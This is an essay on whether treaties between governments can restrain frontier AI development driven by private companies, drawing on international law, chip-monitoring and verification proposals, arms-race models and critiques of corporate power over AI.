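# Whether agreements between states can restrain technology races driven by private firms

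## How a treaty between governments reaches a private firm

Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, and companies are not parties to it. This caused little trouble in nuclear arms control, because the governments that signed the treaties also ordered and paid for the missiles. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes from competing companies that develop it mainly with private money. An agreement between governments about frontier AI therefore has to influence the conduct of companies that did not sign it.

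Some people think that treaties can restrain private developers, provided that governments pass the duties on to them. Others think that private investment has put the race beyond diplomats' control, and a third group expects national regulation to provide most of the restraint, with or without a treaty. All of them make assumptions about the legal steps between a government's signature and a company's decision, so this section begins with those steps.

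An interstate agreement can be a binding treaty or a political understanding, in which governments state their intentions without taking on a legal duty. Neither ordinarily binds a company directly.

### From signature to penalty

Suppose two governments sign a treaty under which nobody on their territory may train an AI system above a certain size without permission. A company in one of the countries is planning such a training run. When the treaty enters into force, the company's legal position usually doesn't change, because the new duty falls only on its government.

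To pass the treaty duty on, the government needs an implementing law, a national statute or regulation that makes the duty binding on people and firms under its jurisdiction. The United States passed one for the ban on chemical weapons. The law has to let officials act before the harm is done, usually by requiring the company to obtain a licence or file a report. Inspectors must be able to check the report against what the company is doing on site, and the penalty for lying or going ahead without a licence must be large enough to matter to the company. If any of these elements is missing, the company can carry on even if the government signed the treaty in good faith.

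An agreement between states can fail to reach firms because of its wording. In 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political document on digital technology. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that the states committed to bringing their own legislation on digital technologies into line with international law but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights. A government could fully comply with the second passage without requiring anything of a company.

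Even where the duty is clear, the legislature may not act, or a later government may undo what an earlier one did. Chesterman gives an example from national policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. The rule was not backed by a treaty. A treaty would have made the reversal a breach of an obligation to other states, which would have given the government more reason to keep the rule, but the reversal would still have freed American companies from the controls.

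One problem with licensing is that officials have to define in advance which activities need a licence. The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They set the threshold by compute, the amount of computing used to train a system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. This threshold is easy to write into a statute, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A threshold that covers the dangerous systems one year may therefore miss them a few years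 later. They let the parties revise the thresholds and add restrictions on research, which are much harder to police than the number of chips.

Under the same proposal, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far less than a frontier data centre, so the limit would affect university departments and fairly small firms as well as the few leading companies. The more organisations it covers, the more the scheme relies on ordinary national policing. Scher and colleagues assign the job of locating the chips to both domestic law-enforcement agencies and intelligence services.

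Penalties fail in more familiar ways. A fine may be smaller than the profit from ignoring the rule, or a prosecutor may be unwilling to bring a case against a large employer. The company may also escape a national rule by moving the work abroad. This is a form of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to firms or countries that the rule does not cover, and preventing it is the main reason for wanting a treaty.

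### When a state answers for a company

International law generally does not make up for a weak statute by holding a state responsible for whatever its companies do. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility that courts and arbitrators cite widely. In its commentary, the Commission rejects attributing to a state the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, partly to keep responsibility within bounds and partly out of respect for the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Attribution means treating an act as the state's own. It covers acts by government organs, by others acting on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, and by bodies exercising governmental authority under national law. A company that trains a model because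 it hopes to sell it falls into none of these categories.

The state can still be responsible for its own conduct. The commentary illustrates this with a killing in 1923, when assassins on Greek soil murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations asked a group of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They replied that it is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to catch and try the criminals. Lawyers now call this standard due diligence. It concerns effort, so a government that legislated, inspected and prosecuted in earnest has met it even if a company evaded the rules.

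The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, applied the same reasoning to private industry in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said that states must regulate private actors with due diligence, and that a state can be held responsible for failing to do so, for example by not passing the laws needed to limit companies' emissions. Granting exploration licences and paying subsidies can also count against a state. Some governments had argued that private actors' emissions are not attributable to states, but the Court answered that the question does not arise, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate.

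This does constrain governments, but its limits matter for AI. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would. More important, the duty to regulate that the Court described came from climate treaties and from the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Due diligence is the standard for how hard a state must try to meet an obligation, so the obligation has to be established first. For frontier AI, that would take a treaty or a persuasive argument that some existing duty already covers the harm. A state seeking compensation must also show a sufficiently direct and certain causal connection between the other state's failure and its own damage, which could be very hard where the harm passes through a company, its customers and software.

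If a treaty expressly requires a state to pass a law, the state is in breach as soon as it fails to do so, according to the Commission, and no other state need prove damage. The government also cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. Germany tried this in the 1920s, after it had refused to let a ship, the *Wimbledon*, through the Kiel Canal. It argued that its neutrality orders forbade the passage, but the international court of the day held that the orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. A modern government whose parliament voted down an AI bill required by a treaty would be in the same position. It would owe other states an explanation and perhaps reparation, but the companies the bill was meant to cover would owe nothing.

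### A treaty written with firms in view

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty is the clearest attempt to close this gap. Article VI makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. The activities of non-governmental entities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Under the general law of responsibility, states can specifically agree to take on more responsibility than the usual rule imposes. Article VI appears to be an example, since a government cannot deny responsibility for a space venture on the ground that it was private.

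Other articles give governments reasons to take the duty seriously. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage that an object launched from its territory does to another state or its people, so a government that lets a careless company launch from its soil may have to pay for the damage. Under Article VIII, the state that registers the object keeps jurisdiction over it in space. These provisions predate by more than fifty years SpaceX's September 2021 launch of four civilians into orbit, the first crewed orbital flight with no professional astronaut aboard.

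Even here, the implementing law has proved a weak point. Companies now plan space businesses that fit none of the older regulatory categories, and people in the United States have disagreed about what Article VI requires of them. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that federal agencies may not use Article VI to block a private venture. A related argument on the space-law site Ground Based Space Matters is that the article is not self-executing, meaning that courts and officials cannot apply it directly without a further statute. If so, an agency needs an Act of Congress before it can block a company.

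If this reading is right, the company could launch its new business without asking anyone, even if the treaty is well drafted. The United States would still owe other states the authorisation and supervision it promised, since a gap in domestic law would not excuse a failure to provide them.

The Outer Space Treaty also provides little means of verification. Representatives of one party may visit another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable notice. There is no matching right to enter a rocket factory or launch site on Earth, where an inspector would learn most about what a company was doing. The parties also agreed to share information about their activities, but only as far as is "feasible and practicable". Still, Article VI shows that states can explicitly accept responsibility for private firms when they want to, and that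 the United States and the Soviet Union did so in the middle of their space race.

### Who sets the pace

That space race was mostly a race between governments. In a privately driven race, companies' investment and commercial rivalry, rather than government orders, set the pace of a technology's development. Under state procurement, the government decides what it wants, pays a contractor to make it, and can end the programme by cancelling the order. A treaty that limits missiles needs few licences or penalties for the manufacturer, because the only lawful customer has agreed to stop buying.

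Many real cases lie between the two. A government may subsidise a chip factory that a company wanted to build anyway. A defence ministry may be one of many customers for an AI system built for the general market. In early 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic publicly disagreed over the company's request that the military not use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. In China, state funds invest in technology companies and officials set targets for whole industries, while the same companies compete hard for users and revenue.

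A useful test of whether a state is driving a race is whether the work would end if the government stopped paying. If the company would instead find other investors and continue, perhaps a little more slowly, a treaty has to reach it through domestic law. International law uses a related but different test, attributing a firm's conduct to the state when the firm exercises governmental authority or acts on state instructions or under state control. A subsidy or a minority shareholding would not normally be enough, so a Chinese company could depend heavily on public money and still count legally as a private actor.

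Private spending on American frontier AI is very large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of the end of October, up from more than $640 billion in January. Amazon's plan is the largest, at $220 billion. Only Microsoft lowered its figure in October, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

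Capital spending pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and much of the AI share goes to serving existing models to customers rather than advancing the frontier. The four companies' capital spending reached $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and went mostly on chips and server sites, according to *Financial Times* figures relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta all spent more cash in the quarter than their businesses brought in. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities to help pay for the buildup, and Meta planned to issue $95 billion. Investors were unhappy, and the companies' combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after the results.

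Public spending is harder to total. In both the United States and China it runs through research grants, defence contracts, tax relief and state investment funds, and in China through provincial and city budgets too. Much of it is not labelled "AI", so any total depends on what is counted, and a ratio of private to public money would be falsely precise. To match the four companies' plans for 2026, a government would have to spend about $2 billion a day. The case for calling the American race privately driven rests more on who made the decisions than on that sum. The companies raised their plans by some $80 billion or more within the year, and the recorded limits on their spending came from suppliers and shareholders.

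### What "restrain" can mean

People who ask whether a treaty could restrain such a race often have different goals. Some may want to ban a product outright, while others may want to slow companies' progress, whatever the product. Others may accept any pace as long as companies meet safety conditions, such as tests before release or security against theft.

The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and Article VI requires states to authorise and supervise private activity in space. The treaty sets no limit on the pace of space activity, and Article I makes space free for all states to explore and use. The number of rockets launched since 1967 is therefore an unfair measure of the treaty's success at restraint, because its drafters were not trying to limit that number.

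Scher and colleagues propose an AI agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would keep these limits in place until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the prohibition would immediately bar companies from repeating the training of models that were already public in 2025. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

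Each of these aims requires the law to do something different to a company. Under a ban, an inspector only has to establish whether the forbidden thing is there, and one clear discovery is enough. Safety conditions require judgement about whether a test was good enough, and repeated access, because a system may change after it passes. A company can also meet every safety condition in a treaty and still be racing. Limits on pace are the most demanding. Governments would need a measure of progress that companies could not easily game, and they would have to hold each company back from a step that is lawful in itself and that its competitors are eager to take.

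## The view that treaties can restrain private developers

People who hold this view accept that a treaty does not bind a company directly, but they think governments can impose its terms on companies if they choose to. They argue that every AI company works inside some state's jurisdiction, and that frontier AI depends on a few firms and on hardware that very few suppliers can make. They also think that many developers would accept a limit if it bound their rivals too, and that governments have imposed treaty duties on private industry before. If all of this is right, governments that agree on a limit can enforce it, and companies will resist it less than the size of their investments suggests.

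### Why governments might manage it

The point about jurisdiction is the least likely to be wrong. A company can change its place of registration more easily than it can move a data centre or several thousand engineers. It could still try to divide the work between countries. Scher and colleagues consider a firm in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and their draft agreement makes each government responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. That works if all three governments have joined, or if those outside the agreement can't get the hardware.

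The argument for treating hardware as the weak spot is that several stages of its production are chokepoints, controlled by only a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. A coalition that included these firms' home governments could largely decide who received new AI chips.

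This argument has some weaknesses. China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country despite American export controls. Taiwan's disputed status would also complicate its participation in any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

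Suppose two companies both think the next generation of AI systems is dangerous. If one stops alone, it loses customers and staff, and does little to reduce the danger because the other builds the system anyway. Scher and colleagues describe worried developers as stuck in this kind of collective action problem. They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A rule that covered everyone would remove the disadvantage of being cautious.

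How much this helps depends on what each company wants. If each most wants everyone to stop, it mainly needs assurance that the others have stopped, and good monitoring might be almost enough. If each most wants to continue while the others stop, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, so the rule also needs penalties.

The evidence that firms would welcome a treaty consists largely of executives' statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man was agreeing to a particular limit when he made them. A company that thinks the risk is small, or that expects to win the race, does not need a rule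 that protects cautious firms from falling behind, and has good reason to lobby against it.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 statute that applied the chemical weapons ban to American firms and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. They also point to private businesses that officials already watch closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without federal inspection staff on site. These inspection rules are national, so they are evidence of what a willing government can demand of a company, but not of whether a treaty can make a government willing.

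### What the draft agreement would do to a company

Take a company that owns a data centre with 50,000 H100s, sells access to an existing model and wants to train a better one. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would first have to declare its chips to its own government. The government would report the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, and update this information at least every 90 days.

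The company would keep its chips, and a data centre of this size could stay where it was. Owners of clusters smaller than about 1,000 chips would have to move their chips into larger monitored sites and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Any transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

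Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that let the company run models for its customers but not train them. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If none of this satisfied them, the company would have to switch the chips off.

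The company could go on selling its existing model but would face tight limits on training a new one. For any run between the reporting level of 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴, it would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computing required. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training. Further training of models that predate the agreement has its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues added it because 50 to 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them.

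These rules would require an American company to let Chinese inspectors examine its training code. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but an inspector who understands a new technique will remember it. The approved list should reduce this problem a little, since code that uses only listed techniques should contain fewer secrets.

Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their draft agreement requires no report below that level. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites.

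Scher and colleagues think officials may be able to police these research rules because the top AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical researchers, and perhaps hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project taking a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware, and officials could easily miss it.

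The agreement would still affect the company mainly through its own government. The draft obliges governments to prohibit large training runs and keep chips in declared facilities, but it sets no penalties for companies. Each government must create or empower an agency to police research, and pass the laws the agency needs to punish violations. If a government neglects these duties, the other parties can call for sanctions or require it to give up AI hardware. As a last resort, they can sabotage or attack the facilities. An attack would affect a private company directly, but no government would launch one over a minor violation such as a late registration form.

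### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a milder scheme called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulation met agreed minimum standards, and national regulators would continue to deal with the companies. They drew on the international bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and measures against money laundering.

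The penalty for weak regulation would be a loss of trade. Members could refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop selling it specialised chips. The organisation could also make these trade bans a condition of certification, so a member that continued this trade would risk losing its own certificate. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, that a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them. A government that passed a good statute and then ignored it could therefore fail.

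If a country lost its certificate, a software company there could no longer sell to its foreign customers, even if it had obeyed every local law. Only its government could fix this, so some companies in this position would probably press for stricter regulation, although industry usually lobbies against it.

The import ban would be hard to apply to physical goods, though. A customs officer can't tell from a gearbox whether an uncertified AI system helped to design it, so enforcement would depend on paperwork from suppliers. The ban is also a weaker threat when the excluded country is more important. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, members would have to give up goods made with many of the leading AI systems, and they might not do so for long.

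Trager and colleagues think a few major powers could found the organisation and use trade to get other countries to join. The plan seems better suited to getting smaller countries to meet a standard that the largest already accept than to changing the minds of the largest. It also leaves out AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

### Finding the chips

A limit on computing is of little use if governments cannot check it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Harack, Trager and colleagues in July 2025, examined which AI agreements states could verify under deliberately difficult assumptions. It assumed that developers could train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might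 also have to cover.

On these assumptions, they judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would put purpose-built verification hardware into data centres, and would need a special data centre, verified by both sides, to check computations without exposing their contents. But they expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years.

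Scher and colleagues, by contrast, believe that their own agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now. Scher is also one of the Oxford study's many authors, who do not all endorse every claim in it. The two assessments probably differ partly because the institute's draft allows far more intrusion. Inspectors would work beside the chips, and the owner would have to turn off anything they could not verify. The Oxford study is a search for methods that states could accept even where they have secrets to protect.

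Both approaches work best on chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as a dangerous system comes to need fewer chips, governments will still be able to monitor declared facilities and track new chips from the factory, but finding undeclared chips will become intractable. They call the scale at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point, and they put it at roughly 10,000 H100s for detecting hidden data centres.

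The reason is mainly cooling. Large data centres need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size, and smaller ones don't. The table lists the external signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe alongside the time that Scher and colleagues calculate a cluster would need to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power drawn | Visible from outside |
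|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore finish a banned training run in under two weeks while looking like part of a hotel. The draft sets the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. One article gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, but because of this difficulty an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

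The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Sales records also help locate chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If someone were hiding those chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

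The leading companies would find it hard to exploit this. Their data centres are very large, and they employ thousands of people who might report a violation. The institute's draft protects such whistleblowers and voids any contract that forbids them to speak. Smaller operators are the greater danger. As the amount of computing needed falls, a little-known firm with 1,000 undeclared chips could do what only a frontier company could have done a few years earlier. The frontier companies could then complain again that the rule binds them but not their rivals.

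Governments could make the limit easier to police by setting it higher, because any violation would then need a larger and more visible site. But a higher limit would also permit more powerful systems, and nobody yet knows at what scale of training they become dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose prohibitions start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

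### The missing political will

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze legal and commercial obstacles, and they accept that these may matter sooner than the technical ones. Critics can fairly say that all these designs have a similar gap. They cover what governments could do after deciding to restrain their companies, but not how to get governments to decide, which is harder.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them to act. They also sketch a gradual route to the full agreement, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information, followed by advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways of checking them.

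The early steps require little of governments, which makes them more plausible. But a government can exchange information for years without affecting its companies' most valuable work. Scher and colleagues do not explain what would persuade it to go further, and they call the sequence hypothetical.

Harack and colleagues offer a better reply, because it does not depend on leaders first changing their minds about the danger. Governments turn down agreements they would otherwise want when they can't tell whether the other side is complying. Near the end of the Cold War, new methods of verifying missiles allowed a wider range of deals and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Work on AI verification now could make more agreements politically possible in the same way.

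Some government would still have to pay for the five years of effort, but that is a much smaller request than a halt. The comparison with missiles is imperfect because better verification eased distrust between two governments that owned the weapons. It would do less about a company that opposed the limit and had influence over its own legislature.

The designs are therefore poor evidence that governments will want to restrain the leading developers, or will still want to after signing, though none of this refutes the claim that they could if they wanted to. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute among the NATO states and China, and asks how the parties would eventually relax it. Finke argues that unless each side can remotely disable the other's chips, the main thing holding a great power to the agreement is the damage that breaking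 it would do to its reputation.

Finke also expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for raising the cap, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. If the cap expired on a set date, developers who expected no renewal could spend the years before then preparing for larger training runs. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. Under this plan, companies would know from the start which organisation they had to persuade, and by when.

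## The view that private investment puts the race beyond treaties

Arms control usually tries to stop a spiral in which each state arms because the other does. Sceptics doubt that this approach would do much to restrain frontier AI. They think that companies would keep building for profit even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, and that inspectors could not police a technology that both offices and armies use. They also point out that the people who decide what to build next work for companies and do not negotiate treaties.

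### Profit or rivalry

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, put the idea of a spiral into mathematical form. In his model, a country's level of arms, x, changes over time according to the equation

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

where y is the rival's level. The rival has a matching equation. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to what its rival has, and a measures the restraint of cost, which grows as the country's own stock grows. The constant g is whatever would push the country to build even if neither side had any arms yet.

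Richardson called the constant g "grievance", but Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson left the terms open, so later researchers could give them other meanings. For AI, x might be the computing power that a country's companies devote to frontier systems, and g would then cover domestic causes of a buildup, such as profit or lobbying.

If two countries have the same k, a and g, they end up at the same level, so y equals x. If a is larger than k, the buildup stops when dx/dt is zero, at x = g/(a − k). Otherwise, cost doesn't restrain the reactions enough, and both levels rise without limit. The table gives two cases with invented numbers.

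| | Rivalry matters most | Profit matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint of cost, a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaction to the rival, k | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Domestic push, g | 10 | 22.5 |
| Level at which each country settles | 50 | 50 |
| Level if k falls to zero | 20 | 45 |
| Level if g halves and k stays the same | 25 | 25 |

If a treaty reassures both governments so well that the two countries stop reacting to each other, the level falls from 50 to 20 where rivalry matters most, but only to 45 where profit matters most. Sceptics think frontier AI resembles the profit case. The big American companies' spending in 2026 fits this view, since the recorded limits on it came from suppliers and shareholders.

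It is hard to prove which case applies, even for ordinary weapons. Richardson took the exponential growth in the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support for his model. But as Smith explains, purely internal processes, such as the influence of a military-industrial complex, could have produced the same growth. For two identical countries, Richardson's equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, so the growth rate depends only on the difference between k and a. A race with k = 0.3 and a = 0.1 grows as fast as one with no reaction to the rival (k = 0) and a = −0.2. A negative a means that a larger stock speeds up further building, perhaps because it creates more suppliers who want the next order.

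Later researchers tried to measure the reaction directly and found little evidence of a stable one. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, according to Smith, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

With AI, k and g are even harder to separate, because companies also react to foreign companies. If a Chinese developer releases a cheap and capable model, an American company may spend more to keep its customers. That extra spending seems to belong in k because its cause is foreign, but the motive is profit and no government has reacted. An agreement that slowed the Chinese developer would also weaken the American company's commercial motive to spend.

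A bigger problem with using the model against treaties is that a treaty can do more than reassure governments. If it works through national law, with licences and penalties for companies, it lowers g. The last row of the table shows that halving g halves the level in both cases, however much rivalry contributes. The model therefore leaves room for treaties to restrain private races, but it suggests that in a profit-driven race, trust between governments achieves little until each government also restrains its own companies. Sceptics can fairly reply that governments find this step the hardest, because companies that stand to gain a great deal can also spend heavily on lobbying.

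### A technology that is hard to inspect

Almost all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, but states have still managed to limit some of it. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe in *International Organization*, tries to explain why states succeed with some technologies and fail with others. It looks at distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

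States need closer inspections to catch cheating when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, closer inspections reveal more secrets, because an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others. When both conditions hold, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal more than states will tolerate.

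They checked this against 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise from their guns and armour. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore limited them without inspections, and governments relied on their own intelligence services instead.

Nuclear technology has the opposite combination. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted this partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the records that the officials feared exposing wider military secrets. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm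 that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s but agreed on no limits. Many ordinary spacecraft could disable a satellite, so a ban would have required inspecting spacecraft in general. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that compliance with a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. The same two governments did agree to detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991.

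Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might help an army plan its own, and a data centre that runs the model may also process confidential work for banks and ministries.

But their theory deals with agreements that ban a technology's military use and permit its civilian use. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues bans large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. This removes much of the detection problem but leaves the disclosure problem, which would be severe if Chinese inspectors had to examine American training code.

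Whether a treaty can restrain AI also depends on which stage of production the treaty controls. People use AI almost everywhere, but companies still train frontier systems in a small number of very large data centres. In that respect, frontier training is more like nuclear enrichment than like drones, which Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone. The resemblance will fade as training needs less computing. Vaynman and Volpe set aside politics and the balance of power to isolate the effect of technology, and they do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

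### Decisions inside a few companies

*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) suggests that the divide between public and private power may matter more than the contest between the West and China, which is how diplomats often describe AI, or the gap between rich and poor countries, which they worry it will widen. The "silicon sovereigns" are the few men who run the leading technology companies.

The research behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, however, companies were responsible for all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Around 70 per cent of people with a new doctorate in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20 per cent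 two decades ago.

In his 2026 essay, Chesterman argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. So negotiators may learn about a new capability only when a company chooses to tell them, and by then its competitors may be close behind.

He also doubts that companies will use this power to restrain themselves. Users have an interest in safer products but almost no leverage over the companies, which have no interest in limits that reduce their profits. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that the need for a financial return would not constrain it. As training costs grew, it added a profit-making structure. In November 2023 the non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and new directors replaced the board.

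This episode is good evidence against relying on a company's constitution. It is weaker evidence against regulation, because a licence condition would bind whoever won the boardroom fight. Chesterman makes an observation more relevant to treaties, which is that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing every specific proposal. If he is right, that is a further reason to discount executives' public warnings about AI. Making companies themselves parties to agreements, as some people propose, would not change what the companies want.

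Chesterman writes that states keep "formidable" powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and companies, and gives American export controls on advanced chips as an example. But he complains that states and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common purpose. This is a weaker claim than saying treaties cannot work, and governments could disprove it by finding such a reason.

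Some of his own suggestions are domestic. In the 2025 essay, he sees a strong argument that technology companies too big to regulate are too big. Breaking them up would probably reduce their influence over governments. It could also leave more companies competing to reach the frontier, which might increase the domestic push, Richardson's g.

### Rivals who might cheat

McBride and Thierer (2025) make a blunter argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published by the American national-security site Lawfare. They support talks between countries about AI safety but want the United States to refuse any binding limit on its AI industry.

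McBride and Thierer doubt that governments could agree on what to require. People disagree about what a safe or fair model looks like even within one country, and an international standard might restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code to check compliance, and McBride and Thierer think they are very unlikely to get it, given the money and security interests at stake. They also expect authoritarian states to cheat, so that a treaty would hold back the United States while China caught up or overtook it.

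The objection about values is strong against a treaty that requires AI to be "safe" or "fair", but much weaker against a limit on the computing power used in training, which inspectors can measure without deciding what is fair.

The objection about access is now partly out of date. McBride and Thierer noted that companies had refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their technology. By mid-2026, according to Chesterman, cybersecurity worries had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. But the scheme is voluntary, and companies that take part have not thereby agreed to let China's government examine their models.

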